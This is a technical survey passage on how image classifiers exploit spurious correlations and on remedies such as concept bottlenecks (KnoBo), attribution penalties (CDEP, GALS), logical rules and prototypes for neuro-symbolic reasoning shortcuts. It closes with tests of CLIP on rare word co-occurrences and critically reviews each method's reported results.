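where w is the classifier's weight for that pair and tanh squeezes it into the range from −1 to 1. If s is +1, a weight of 1 costs 0.24, a weight of 0 costs 1 and a weight of −1 costs 1.76. The penalty is therefore highest for weights with the wrong sign, but it also discourages the classifier from ignoring a concept.

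### Ten datasets with a reversed confound

Yang and colleagues tested KnoBo on ten datasets, each with two classes and one confound, a spurious attribute that they deliberately paired with the label. In training, every image of one class came from one group of patients and every image of the other class came from another. The test set reversed this pairing. For example, if all the training images of collapsed lung tissue came from men and all those of fluid around the lungs came from women, the test images of collapsed tissue would come from women and those of fluid from men.

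Five datasets use X-rays. Their confounds are sex, age (30 or under versus 60 or over), position (standing or lying down), race (white or Black) and source (the NIH or Stanford's CheXpert collection). The other five use images of skin lesions, and their confounds are sex, age, body site (head or limbs), skin colour and hospital (Barcelona or Vienna). Training sets range from 1,800 to 5,000 images.

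Each training set is therefore missing two of the four combinations of class and patient group. As when landbirds appear only on land and waterbirds only on water, a model can succeed on the reversed test only by using information from outside the training set. Guessing would score 50%, and a model that used only the confound would score 0%.

| Out-of-distribution accuracy, per cent | Fine-tuned network | Concept data, no bottleneck | KnoBo |
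|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray: sex | 30.9 | 74.3 | 78.6 |
| X-ray: age | 3.2 | 53.8 | 38.8 |
| X-ray: position | 2.7 | 39.0 | 45.3 |
| X-ray: race | 48.2 | 76.4 | 79.0 |
| X-ray: source | 0.1 | 31.8 | 52.3 |
| Skin: sex | 69.0 | 78.3 | 79.7 |
| Skin: age | 61.3 | 66.0 | 67.7 |
| Skin: body site | 38.3 | 50.2 | 58.8 |
| Skin: skin colour | 59.2 | 73.1 | 75.8 |
| Skin: hospital | 10.0 | 27.9 | 77.5 |

The fine-tuned network is a large vision transformer with the same medical pretraining. Compared with it, KnoBo raised average out-of-distribution accuracy from 17.0% to 58.8% on X-rays and from 47.6% to 70.5% on skin lesions. (The five skin results in the table actually average 71.9%.) In-distribution accuracy fell from 96.7% to 89.7% on X-rays and from 95.6% to 86.0% on skin lesions.

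These are large gains, but 58.8% is not far above guessing. On the X-ray datasets where age or position was the confound, KnoBo still scored below 50%, so its predictions followed the confound more often than the disease. Completely reversing the confound is also a harsher test than most real changes between hospitals.

The ten datasets without a built-in confound covered X-rays and skin lesions. On X-rays, KnoBo averaged 73.1%, compared with 70.2% for the fine-tuned network and 73.8% for a linear classifier on fixed features. On skin lesions, KnoBo averaged 78.1%, compared with 84.3% for the fine-tuned network and 82.8% for the linear classifier. Yang and colleagues attribute KnoBo's lower score on skin lesions to the smaller set of machine-written descriptions used to train its detectors.

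### What caused KnoBo's gain

KnoBo differs from the fine-tuned network in several ways at once. Yang and colleagues ran enough controls to separate some of them:

| Average out-of-distribution accuracy, per cent | X-rays | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned network | 17.0 | 47.6 |
| Linear classifier on fixed features | 30.7 | 52.1 |
| The same, after training the features on the concept data | 55.1 | 59.1 |
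| KnoBo without the sign penalty | 48.1 | 69.1 |
| KnoBo | 58.8 | 70.5 |

The middle row is the control called "concept data, no bottleneck" in the previous table. Yang and colleagues trained the image encoder to match images with the PubMed concepts, using the same labels from reports, and then fitted an ordinary linear classifier to its features. This produced 91% of KnoBo's gain on X-rays and half of it on skin lesions. So most of the X-ray improvement did not require a bottleneck.

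KnoBo's remaining lead comes mainly from the two datasets where the confound is the source of the image. It was 20.5 points ahead of the control on the X-ray source dataset and 49.6 points ahead on the skin hospital dataset. On the other four X-ray datasets, the control was slightly better on average, at 60.9% against 60.4%. On the other four skin datasets, KnoBo led by 3.6 points. This may be because scanners and cameras leave traces throughout an image, which a long list of general features records more fully than 150 concept scores do.

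The sign penalty added 10.7 points on X-rays, and without it KnoBo did worse than the control. This is the best evidence that medical knowledge helped beyond supplying extra training data, since the penalty contains only judgements about which findings go with which disease. But any penalty that stops a classifier from fitting its training data closely might reduce its reliance on a shortcut. Repeating the experiment with randomly chosen signs would show how much the medical content matters.

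Preventing the model from bypassing the concepts also seems important. Yang and colleagues tested an earlier method that uses the same list of concepts but adds a second classifier with direct access to the image features. Its out-of-distribution accuracy was 30.6% on X-rays and 52.0% on skin lesions, almost identical to that of the linear classifier without concepts. The earlier method also used a weaker way of detecting the concepts, which may explain part of the difference. Still, when the model could use either the concepts or a perfect shortcut, nothing in its training favored the concepts.

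The source of the concepts had little effect. Yang and colleagues compared PubMed with other reference works and with simply asking GPT-4 for concepts. The figures below are averages of in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy, so they give equal weight to the pairings seen in training and the reversed ones:

| Source of concepts | X-rays | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 without documents | 72.9 | 78.4 |
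| Medical textbooks | 72.0 | 77.5 |
| Wikipedia | 72.8 | 77.6 |
| StatPearls (a medical reference) | 73.4 | 77.1 |
| PubMed | 74.3 | 78.3 |

Using PubMed scored 1.4 points higher than plain prompting on X-rays and 0.1 lower on skin lesions, while using textbooks scored slightly lower than prompting on both. Yang and colleagues don't report the spread between runs, so differences this small may be chance. Looking up medical knowledge in documents added little to accuracy, but that doesn't mean the knowledge is useless, because GPT-4 had presumably read plenty of medical text in training. A practical advantage of documents is that a doctor can check where a concept came from.

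The detectors' training data may matter as much as the concepts. The MIMIC-CXR images show lung findings in men and women, young and old, so a detector trained on them learns what a finding looks like in some of the combinations missing from the confounded training sets. GPT-4 derived one PubMed concept, "Is there lung collapse?", from a search for atelectasis, the medical term for collapsed lung tissue. Atelectasis is also one of the two classes in three of the five X-ray datasets, so for these datasets KnoBo had something close to a disease detector trained on data without the confound.

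Cutting the number of reports per concept from 2,000 to 100 lowered the combined average on confounded X-rays only from 74.3% to 72.5%. But 100 reports for each of 150 concepts still make 15,000 labels, and the image encoder was pretrained on the whole collection. The standard linear classifier used the same encoder, so exposure to the images alone does not explain the gain. That leaves the labels for specific findings and the medical judgement in choosing them as possible explanations. Testing detectors for findings irrelevant to the diagnosis could help separate the two.

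Yang and colleagues offer a different explanation, that standard networks lack suitable built-in assumptions for medical images. They compared features from untrained networks with raw pixels. Features from an untrained vision transformer beat pixels by 14.7 points on natural photographs, but lost by 2.6 points on X-rays and were about equal on skin lesions. This difference between image types is real, but it does little to explain the failures on the confounded datasets, because the networks that failed there had been extensively pretrained.

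### What can pass through a bottleneck

A bottleneck blocks a shortcut only if the concept scores contain no trace of it. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines task leakage as

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y),

where C is the true value of a concept, Ĉ is the model's score for it, Y is the label and I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Suppose a detector gives images with ground-glass opacity a score of 0.91 if they come from one hospital and 0.94 if they come from another. Both scores mean "yes", but the final classifier can use the difference to identify the hospital. KnoBo passes on probabilities, so this could happen there as well.

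*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) explains that concept scores can be accurate and still leak information beyond the concepts themselves. It proposes testing for this by comparing a classifier trained on the scores with one trained on the true concepts. If the scores predict the label better, they must contain this extra information.

*Concept Flow Models* (2026) reports a more drastic test, in which bottlenecks built on random concepts could still classify the ten types of object in CIFAR-10. A design meant to limit leakage reached 75% accuracy, where chance is 10%, and an ordinary bottleneck scored higher. High accuracy therefore doesn't show that a model uses its concepts as their names suggest. KnoBo's reversed test is more demanding, because leaked information about the confound lowers the score.

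The list of concepts can also be faulty. Two medical students rated 30 of KnoBo's PubMed concepts for X-rays at 3.70 out of 4 for relevance but only 2.77 for being verifiable from the image. Across all the sources, the concepts the students rejected included whether a lesion had changed over time, which a single picture can't show. They also judged "Is the lesion located on the surface of extremities?" irrelevant to diagnosis. Body site is the confound in one of the skin datasets, so a list with this question would tell the model to look for the shortcut.

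Later work has found that bottlenecks do not protect against every kind of change. *Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026) altered images of birds and common objects and compared standard classifiers with concept-based ones. The bottleneck changed where the model was sensitive but did not consistently make it more robust. *Adaptive Concept Bottleneck for Foundation Models Under Distribution Shifts* (2024) describes three ways a bottleneck can fail on new data: the detectors may respond to low-level changes in the image, the final classifier may go wrong when the distribution of concept scores changes, and the concept list may omit something the new data requires.

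In principle, a doctor could correct a wrong concept by hand and let the model update its diagnosis. However, *Training-free Test-time Improvement for Explainable Medical Image Classification* (2025) reports that, on medical images from new sources, such corrections do not consistently improve accuracy and often need specialist knowledge.

Another approach is to tell the model what to ignore. *Explaining Domain Shifts in Language* (Zeng et al.) uses a language model to describe visual styles and settings that the training images may lack, and adds a penalty that limits the influence of these descriptions on the final prediction. This improved the out-of-distribution accuracy of several concept-based models. The method doesn't require examples of the new settings, but it can help only with differences that the language model describes.

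### Penalising the use of a known shortcut

If a developer knows what the shortcut looks like, training can penalise the model for using it. *Interpretations are Useful* (Rieger, Singh and colleagues, 2019) introduces one such method, CDEP, and tests it on an archive of skin images. About half of the harmless lesions appear with a coloured patch, such as a band-aid, and none of the cancers do, so a model can learn to treat a patch as a sign that a lesion is harmless.

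CDEP splits the network's output into two parts,

output = β + γ,

where β is the contribution of a chosen set of pixels and γ is everything else. It calculates the split layer by layer as the image passes through the network. Training then minimises

classification error + λ · Σ |β − target|,

where the sum runs over the marked regions, the target is the contribution that each region should make, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. For the coloured patches, the target is zero.

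The developer has to know that patches are a problem and locate them in every training image. Rieger and colleagues located the patches automatically by dividing each image into regions and selecting those whose colour differed strongly from typical light skin. On images of darker skin, this rule might mark healthy skin as a patch.

They compared CDEP with ordinary training, with an older method that penalises gradients, and with removing the patched images from the training set. F1 in the table combines the share of cancers found with the share of cancer predictions that are correct, and a perfect score is 1.

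| | AUC, test images without patches | F1, without patches | AUC, all test images | F1, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Patched images removed | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.44 |
| CDEP | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.94 | 0.60 |

CDEP did best, but removing the patched images achieved about half the gain without any new method. The archive has no images of a cancer next to a patch, so the test leaves out the most dangerous case, where a model that has learned this shortcut would be most likely to miss the cancer. The small gain in the table may therefore understate the benefit of CDEP.

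Experiments with handwritten digits show that penalties on a region are effective when the shortcut is in a separate part of the image, and much less so when it covers the same pixels as the evidence. In one dataset, a grey square in a corner of the image indicated the digit in training but was misleading in the test. Accuracy was 60.1% with ordinary training, 97.2% with CDEP and 99.0% with the gradient penalty. In another dataset, each digit had its own colour in training, and the test inverted the colours. Rieger and colleagues penalised the contribution of single pixels, which carry colour but not shape. This raised accuracy from 0.2% to 31.0%, while the gradient penalty left it at 0.2%.

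### Guiding attention with a description

Marking a shortcut in every image takes work, and developers often don't know what the shortcut is. Petryk, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *On Guiding Visual Attention with Language Specification*, specify the object of interest instead. Their method, GALS, gives CLIP a short text such as "a photo of a bird" and computes a map of the image regions that made the picture match the text. A separate classifier then learns to rely on those regions, by minimising

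classification error + λ · average of |dy/dx · (1 − A)|.

The gradient, dy/dx, measures how much the classifier's output changes when a pixel changes slightly. A is the map's value for that pixel, from 0 (irrelevant) to 1 (relevant). A pixel with A = 0.9 counts a tenth as much in the penalty as one with A = 0. The classifier can still use the background if this reduces its errors enough. After training, the classifier runs without the text or CLIP.

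Petryk and colleagues tested GALS on the usual Waterbirds dataset and on a version in which every waterbird in the training set is on water and every landbird is on land.

| Worst-group accuracy, per cent | 95% on the usual background | 100% on the usual background |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, zero-shot | 43.5 | 43.5 |
| Linear classifier on CLIP features | 56.9 | 32.2 |
| Ordinary training | 73.1 | 34.3 |
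| Classes weighted equally | 73.7 | 34.8 |
| Learned attention, no text | 65.0 | 41.6 |
| GALS | 76.5 | 56.7 |

The description helped most when the training images contained no exceptions. GALS was then 15 points better than the best alternative, although its score of 56.7% is still close to guessing. With 5% exceptions, it was 2.9 points better than weighting the classes equally, only slightly more than the spread between runs. Where exceptions exist, labelling them appears to help far more, since Sagawa and colleagues reached 91.4% on the usual dataset when they gave the training algorithm each image's group.

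CLIP alone was poor at telling landbirds from waterbirds but could often find the bird. The prompt mentions only "a bird", which applies to every image, so CLIP does not have to recognise the class. A prompt like "a photo of a waterbird" would be riskier, because CLIP might associate the phrase with water and mark a lake as relevant.

Petryk and colleagues also showed that changing the text could change what the classifier learned from the same images and labels. In the version without exceptions, the labels fit "landbird or waterbird" and "land or water" equally well. The researchers replaced the bird prompts with phrases such as "a photo of a landscape" and tested whether the classifier recognised the background. Worst-group accuracy rose from 72.9% with ordinary training to about 80.2%. Only the description indicated which task was intended, so this is good evidence that its meaning mattered,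 whereas the class descriptions still helped after shuffling.

The gains were smaller or more mixed on real photographs. On photographs of five kinds of red meat, with the prompt "a photo of meat", accuracy rose from 67.4% to 71.2%. On COCO images of people, the prompt was "a photo of a person", and the training set had more than twice as many men as women. The share of women labelled correctly rose from 66.8% to 74.2%, but the share of men fell from 83.6% to 79.8%, so GALS made the results more equal partly by mislabelling more men.

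Even with guidance, the classifier often relied on the wrong region. Petryk and colleagues checked whether the most influential point in each image lay on the bird. Guidance raised the share of images where it did from 60.0% to 69.4% on the usual Waterbirds, and from 46.5% to 59.3% on the version without exceptions. Some of the remaining errors occurred in images where CLIP had failed to find the bird.

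GALS adapts the gradient penalty that lowered accuracy in Rieger and colleagues' experiments. The difference in results may come from tuning. The penalty's memory requirements limited Rieger and colleagues to small batches, and they could not try many settings. Petryk and colleagues chose their settings on the evenly divided Waterbirds validation set, which favours models that ignore the background. A developer who doesn't know the bias would not have such a set.

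GALS therefore requires less from the developer than CDEP does, but it still assumes that the shortcut lies outside the described object. Petryk and colleagues give the example of estimating a person's age when age correlates with race in the training data, where the same pixels indicate both. Similarly, a model restricted to the lungs in hospital scans could probably still recognise which hospital a scan came from.

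## Logical rules, and why correct rules can leave wrong concepts

A logical rule limits which answers a model can give, whereas marking or describing part of an image limits what the model can use as evidence. For example, the rule "only people and animals can ride" rules out a chair riding a bicycle without describing what riding looks like. People can write such rules without looking at a dataset, so the rules don't necessarily share its skew. However, a model can obey a correct rule and still misidentify the things the rule refers to.

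### Turning a rule into a training loss

Logic tensor networks (LTNs) are neural networks that learn from logical statements as well as labelled examples. Donadello and Serafini (2019), in *Compensating Supervision Incompleteness with Prior Knowledge in Semantic Image Interpretation*, applied them to the Visual Relationship Dataset (VRD), whose labels are triples such as person–ride–horse. They wrote a separate rule for each type of object that cannot be the subject or the object of a predicate. In this form, "only people and animals can ride" becomes a list of rules such as

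for all x and y: ride(x, y) → not chair(x).

In ordinary logic, such a statement is either true or false. A network's outputs lie anywhere between 0 and 1, so LTNs use fuzzy logic, which extends "not" and "if ... then" to these values:

truth of "not A" = 1 − A

truth of "if A then B" = min(1, 1 − A + B).

Suppose the network gives "ride" a score of 0.8 for a chair and a bicycle. The object detector has already identified the chair, so "not chair" has a truth value of 0 and the rule has a truth value of 1 − 0.8 + 0 = 0.2. Training can raise this value by lowering the score for "ride". If the chair is replaced by a person, "not chair" has a truth value of 1, so the rule is fully true whatever the score and has no effect.

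Training then maximises

n / (1/t₁ + 1/t₂ + … + 1/tₙ) − λ · (sum of squared weights),

where t₁ to tₙ are the truth values of all the labelled examples and rules, and λ is a very small constant. The first term is the harmonic mean, which gives low values more influence than an ordinary average does. For truth values of 0.2, 1 and 1, the harmonic mean is 0.43 and the ordinary average is 0.73. Donadello and Serafini also average over the cases of each rule, so that one exception, such as a circus dog on a horse, does not make the whole rule false.

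The network that predicts the predicate receives the types of the two objects, the coordinates of their boxes, and measures such as overlap, relative size, distance and angle, but no pixels.

### Results on unseen triples

Donadello and Serafini trained ten models with the rules and ten without. They tested them on VRD's unseen triples, both with the correct objects given (predicate detection) and with detected objects (relationship detection).

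| Unseen triples, per cent | Without rules | With rules |
|---|---|---|
| Predicate detection, recall@100 | 74.7 | 77.2 |
| Predicate detection, recall@50 | 56.3 | 57.3 |
| Relationship detection, recall@100 | 14.7 | 14.4 |
| Relationship detection, recall@50 | 10.0 | 10.5 |

In predicate detection, the rules raised recall@100 by 2.5 points, and results varied between runs by less than a point. This is good evidence of a small benefit. With detected objects, the rules helped only at recall@50, by half a point.

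Other design choices mattered more. Without any rules, adding the measures of overlap, size, distance and angle raised recall@100 from 71.1% to 74.7%. Replacing the harmonic mean with the truth of the least true statement lowered recall to 69.9%, and the rules then made no difference. Donadello and Serafini explain that training can get stuck on one predicate that is too hard to learn.

These scores can't be compared directly with the 16.6% of the best semantic prior on the same triples, because that model had to choose one predicate per pair, while the LTNs could propose all 70. When also allowed to propose all 70, the models of Yu and colleagues, which used word statistics, reached about 75% or 76%. Hand-written rules were therefore only slightly better than statistics from text and training labels.

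Donadello and Serafini wrote the rules by hand rather than deriving them from the dataset, and suggest that developers could also get them from linguistic databases that list which kinds of things can perform an action. But much of what the rules contain is already in the training data. The LTNs treat every pair of boxes without the label "ride" as a negative example, and when the possible rider is a chair, the rule and the negative example have the same truth value. The rule does add information about which missing labels to trust. If a person and a horse lack the label "ride", the annotator may have left it out, but if the possible rider is a chair, the label is rightly missing because chairs never ride anything.

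The final scores also still included part of the training set's skew. Before ranking the predictions, Donadello and Serafini multiplied each score by the predicate's frequency in the training set, which favours common predicates. They did this with and without rules, so it does not explain the difference between the two sets of results.

### Correct sums from misread digits

The VRD annotators had labelled the predicates, and the detector supplied the object types, so the model did not have to learn what these words meant from the rules. Many neuro-symbolic models do have to learn the meaning of their concepts from rules. These models use a neural network to predict concepts from an image and a logical rule to derive the label from those concepts. This resembles a concept bottleneck, except that the rule is fixed in advance and the concepts usually have no labels of their own.

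A common test shows the model two handwritten digits and gives only their sum as the label. DeepProbLog, a widely used neuro-symbolic system, calculates the probability of a sum s as

p(sum = s) = Σ p(first digit = a) · p(second digit = b), over all pairs with a + b = s.

Training raises this probability for the correct sum. If the images show 4 and 6, the model gets the best possible score whether it reads them as 4 and 6 or as 9 and 1.

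Marconato, Bontempo and colleagues (2023), in *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning*, call this kind of error a reasoning shortcut: the model obeys the rules and predicts every training label correctly, but misreads the concepts. Unlike the shortcuts in Waterbirds, it does not require a spurious attribute. They give the example of a training set with only four sums:

0 + 6 = 6, 4 + 6 = 10, 2 + 8 = 10, 4 + 8 = 12.

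A network that reads each digit separately can get all four right in either of these ways:

| Digit in the image | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct reading | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Reasoning shortcut | 5 | 7 | 9 | 1 | 3 |

The shortcut reads 0, 2 and 4 as digits five higher, and 6 and 8 as digits five lower. Each training sum combines one digit from the first group with one from the second, so the errors cancel. Errors of one, two, three or four cancel in the same way, so there are five wrong solutions in all.

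On a new combination such as 2 + 4, the model classifies the digits as 7 and 9 and answers 16. It gets 2 + 6 right because those digits come from different groups. Adding a single new combination from within a group, such as 0 + 2 = 2, would rule out all five wrong solutions, whereas more images of the same four sums would not correct the error. Covering more combinations also helped in the experiments with shapes and colours.

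DeepProbLog learned such a shortcut in practice. Marconato and colleagues trained it first on the four sums and then on sums of odd digits. Its accuracy on new combinations, such as an odd digit with an even one, was only about 10%. Some of this failure may have occurred because the model forgot the first task while learning the second.

A later experiment avoided that problem by training on all the sums together, using 16 of the 100 possible pairs of digits, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd ones. Three neuro-symbolic methods predicted the sums well but misread nearly every digit. Their average F1 scores were between 85% and 99% for the sums and at most 0.3% for the digits.

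### Counting the wrong solutions

The later experiment comes from Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, who also prove how many wrong solutions a task allows. Write g for the true concepts in an image and α(g) for the concepts that the network reads. The rule β turns concepts into a label, S is the set of concept combinations in the training data, and A is the set of all readings α that the network could learn. The number of solutions that get every training label right is

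N = Σ 1[β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in S], summed over all α in A.

The bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. One of the N solutions is the correct reading, so the other N − 1 are reasoning shortcuts.

The rules affect the count through β. If many combinations of concepts lead to the same label, the network has many ways to predict the correct label from the wrong concepts. The training combinations affect the count through S, because each one adds a condition that a wrong reading must satisfy. In the example with four sums, N is 6. The count also depends on the network's design. If the network could read each pair of digits as a whole, there would be 7 ways to make 6, 9 ways to make each 10 and 7 ways to make 12, which gives 7 × 9 × 9 × 7 = 3,969 readings of the four training combinations.

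The theorem assumes that each image clearly shows its concepts and that the concepts determine the label. It counts only solutions that give each combination one definite reading. In DeepProbLog and similar systems, mixtures of these readings can also fit the labels. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, explain that N = 1 guarantees correct concepts in such systems, given unlimited data and a model that fits the labels perfectly. If N is larger, the model may still learn the right concepts, but the labels do not favor them over the other solutions.

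The theorem also assumes that everything else in the image, such as handwriting style, varies independently of the concepts. This assumption fails in Waterbirds, where the background is correlated with the type of bird. If the two always matched in training, a webbed-feet detector that responded to water would also satisfy the rule "a bird with webbed feet is a waterbird". This is the same risk noted earlier for concept bottlenecks, and a count of N = 1 would not rule it out.

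### Shortcuts with complete coverage

Even a training set with every combination of concepts can allow reasoning shortcuts. In the simplest example, each image shows two bits and is labeled by whether they differ. The images 00 and 11 share one label, and 01 and 10 share the other. A model can therefore map each image to either of two bit pairs and still predict the right label. This gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible mappings for the four images, 15 of them wrong.

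In general, if M combinations share a label, they multiply the number of solutions by M to the power of M. With three bits and a label that says whether the number of ones is odd, each label has four combinations. These are the numbers of solutions when all eight combinations are in the training set:

| Remedy | Solutions that fit every label |
|---|---|
| None | 4⁴ × 4⁴ = 65,536 |
| Concept labels for one combination per label | 4³ × 4³ = 4,096 |
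| Requiring different readings for different combinations | 4! × 4! = 576 |
| Both of these | 3! × 3! = 36 |
| Reading each bit separately, in the same way | 1 |

Marconato and colleagues tested whether training finds the wrong solutions in practice. For each of the three methods, they trained models until 30 of them fitted the labels almost perfectly. On the three-bit task, all of these models had learned a reasoning shortcut. On digit addition with all 100 pairs, 96.7% of the DeepProbLog models had learned one, as had 82.9% of those using a method called semantic loss and 100% of the LTNs. When the networks had to read each bit or digit separately, none learned a shortcut on either task.

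Processing each concept separately does not always stop a model from confusing them. Suppose a self-driving car must stop if it detects a red light or a pedestrian. A model that mistakes each for the other will still choose the right action in every combination, so no training set for this rule can reveal the error. If someone reused the model in an ambulance that may pass red lights in an emergency, it could drive on when a pedestrian is in the road. When the training data covers every combination, the confusion causes errors only under new rules, but when some combinations are missing, the model can also make errors under the original rule.

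### Adding tasks, reconstruction and concept labels

Training the same concepts on several tasks can remove shortcuts without any concept labels. In the example with four sums, suppose the model also has to predict products. The shortcut reads 0 and 6 as 5 and 1, so it gives a product of 5 instead of 0. None of the other wrong solutions gives the correct product either. Marconato and colleagues tested this on a small set of digit pairs:

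| Average F1 on the digits, per cent | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | LTN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sums only | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Products only | 37.6 | 76.1 | 78.1 |
| Sums and products | 99.8 | 99.8 | 98.3 |

The difficulty is finding a second task that depends on the same concepts in a different way. For example, learning that a car must also stop for cyclists would not help a model tell pedestrians from red lights.

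Reconstruction requires the model to redraw the image from the concepts it has read and a description of the handwriting style. This discourages it from giving two different digits the same reading. In the example with four sums, it would eliminate the errors of one to four, each of which merges at least two digits, but not the error of five, which gives every digit a different wrong reading.

Labelling some concepts directly is more effective in theory. In the same example, knowing that one image shows a 4 is enough to identify all the other digits. But training may not find the solution that the labels allow. When Marconato and colleagues labelled every 4 and 9 in the task with 16 pairs, DeepProbLog's F1 on the digits was only 0.1%. Its F1 on the sums was 85%, so training had not found any solution that fit the labels.

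### Prototypes

Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, make better use of a few concept labels by comparing each new image with labelled examples. The network turns the labelled images of a concept into lists of numbers and averages them to form a prototype. The probability that a new image shows concept c is then

exp(−d_c²) / (sum of exp(−d²) over all the concepts),

where d_c is the distance between the new image's numbers and the prototype for c. The rule still determines which readings give the right sum, but the error it produces now depends on these distances. Training therefore tends to move an image towards a prototype that it already resembles, instead of towards any digit that gives the right sum.

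They tested this on the task with 16 pairs, using one labelled image for each of the ten digits, and compared it with earlier remedies. The entropy remedy in the table encourages a model to use all ten digits equally often. A score of 1 is perfect.

| Average F1 on the digits | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | LTN |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Reconstruction | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
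| Entropy | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.55 |
| Labels for every 4 and 9 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Entropy and labels | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.98 |
| Reconstruction, entropy and labels | 0.98 | 0.35 | 0.95 |
| Pretraining on one image per digit, with altered copies | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| Prototypes, one image per digit | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

No earlier remedy worked reliably on its own. For DeepProbLog and LTNs, some combinations worked as well as prototypes, but they needed a label for every 4 and 9. The control, pretraining on the same labelled images without prototypes, produced between 38% and 55% of the gain, so the labels alone do not explain the result.

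In another task, with coloured shapes, the labels accounted for nearly all of the improvement. DeepProbLog's F1 on the concepts rose from 0.25 to 0.91 with pretraining and to 0.94 with prototypes. Prototypes also depended on having a labelled example of each concept, and their F1 fell to 0.65 when one concept had none and to 0.42 when two had none.

Two papers continue this work. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) also uses a single labelled example per concept. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (Takemura and Inoue, 2026) instead changes how the network connects to the rules, by linking each network output to exactly one logical statement. This significantly reduced shortcuts on several handwritten-digit tasks.

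Reading concepts separately removed the shortcuts in the tests with complete coverage, but it has a drawback. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) cites a finding that models which treat concepts as independent cannot properly express uncertainty about their combinations. Suppose two images are labelled with the sum 6, and a model cannot distinguish 0 and 6 from 5 and 1. If it gives each possible digit a probability of one half, it also gives a probability of one quarter to 0 and 1, and the same to 5 and 6. Half of its probability then goes to pairs with the wrong sum. Training therefore pushes the model to assign high probability to one pair, even though the label fits both.

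A developer can check some tasks for this problem before training. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) includes a program that counts the wrong solutions a task allows. The program works for every task in the suite except the one with real driving scenes.

The remedies have also been least successful on that driving task. The model must choose actions such as stopping or turning left, based on 21 concepts such as whether the road is clear. Marconato and colleagues found that labelling the concepts raised DeepProbLog's average F1 on them from 39.4% to 60.5%, but lowered its F1 on the actions from 71.4% to 68.2%. Andolfi and Giunchiglia labelled the concepts in only 126 images and used a different average. Prototypes raised the concept score on that average from 0.08 to 0.16, but the spread between runs was about 0.15, so even this small gain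 is uncertain.

Their theory assumes that the network groups images of the same concept around one prototype. This is fairly easy with handwritten digits on a plain background. With photographs, the network may instead group images by background or lighting, especially if these often appear with a concept in the training data. A single labelled photograph of a duck on a lake could then produce a prototype for lakes as much as for ducks.

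## Tests of large pretrained image-text models

Prototypes give a network one labelled example of each concept. CLIP and similar models learn from hundreds of millions of captioned web images, so a combination missing from a small dataset may well appear in their pretraining data. But the joint label distribution of the web is also skewed, and models that combine an image encoder with a language model learn the skew of written text as well. Researchers have measured whether these models do worse on things that rarely occur together, and whether expectations learned from text can override what a picture shows.

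### Measuring how often words occur together

When CLIP fails on an unusual pair of objects, the pairing may not be the reason, because unusual pairs often contain an object that is rare by itself. Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, separate the two effects with pointwise mutual information (PMI). It compares how often two words share a caption with how often they would do so by chance:

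PMI(c₁, c₂) = log [p(c₁, c₂) / (p(c₁) · p(c₂))].

PMI is zero if the words occur independently, positive if they occur together more often than they would by chance, and negative if less often. In Waterbirds, for example, 825 images would show a waterbird on land if bird type and background were independent, but only 56 do. The PMI of "waterbird" and "land" is therefore ln(56/825), or −2.7, while for "landbird" and "land" it is +0.2.

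Qu and Xie calculated PMI for pairs of 21,718 words, each of which occurs more than 10,000 times in the captions of LAION-400M. Their example values are all negative, such as −17.9 for "breakfast" and "banana" and −23.0 for "muffin" and "rifle", because they divide the counts by the vocabulary size instead of the number of captions. This shifts every value by the same amount, so it does not affect comparisons. With natural logarithms, the difference between these two values means "breakfast" and "banana" occur together about 160 times as often, relative to chance, as "muffin" and "rifle".

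### Rare pairs and CLIP's accuracy

For their main test, Qu and Xie chose 200,000 pairs of words in which one word named an ImageNet class and the other did not. A language model wrote a caption for each pair, and an image generator drew the scene. A CLIP model trained on LAION-400M was then tested on identifying the ImageNet class in each image. Its accuracy was 14 percentage points lower on the 5% of images with the lowest PMI than on the 5% with the highest, and the correlation between PMI and accuracy was 0.97.

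The correlation of 0.97 makes the effect look stronger than it is. CLIP gets each image either right or wrong, so a correlation this high must come from average accuracy over groups of images with similar PMI, and averaging removes most of the variation between images. If PMI followed a bell curve and accuracy rose steadily with it, a 14-point gap would correspond to a correlation of only about 0.07 across single images. The 14-point gap is therefore the more useful figure, because PMI predicts average accuracy well but only weakly predicts whether CLIP will recognise the object in a particular picture.

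The quality of the generated pictures could also explain part of the gap. Image generators draw unfamiliar combinations less reliably, as the experiments with shapes and colours showed, so a rifle may be drawn worse when it is next to a muffin. Qu and Xie acknowledge this limitation. Their second test reduces the problem by using real ImageNet photographs for the main object. They generated a picture of a second object, cut it out and pasted it into the photograph at a random position, at no more than a tenth of the photograph's size. Accuracy was still 10 points lower with the least expected objects than with the most expected ones. The correlation was 0.75.

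This gap combines two effects, because a familiar second object can raise accuracy and an unfamiliar one can lower it. It therefore measures how much accuracy depends on the second object, not how much accuracy CLIP loses on unusual pictures compared with photographs that contain no second object. In ordinary photographs, a spoon is evidence that the round object next to it is a bowl, and a model following Bayes' rule would use it. A pasted spoon provides no such evidence, so a model that relies on it is taking a shortcut.

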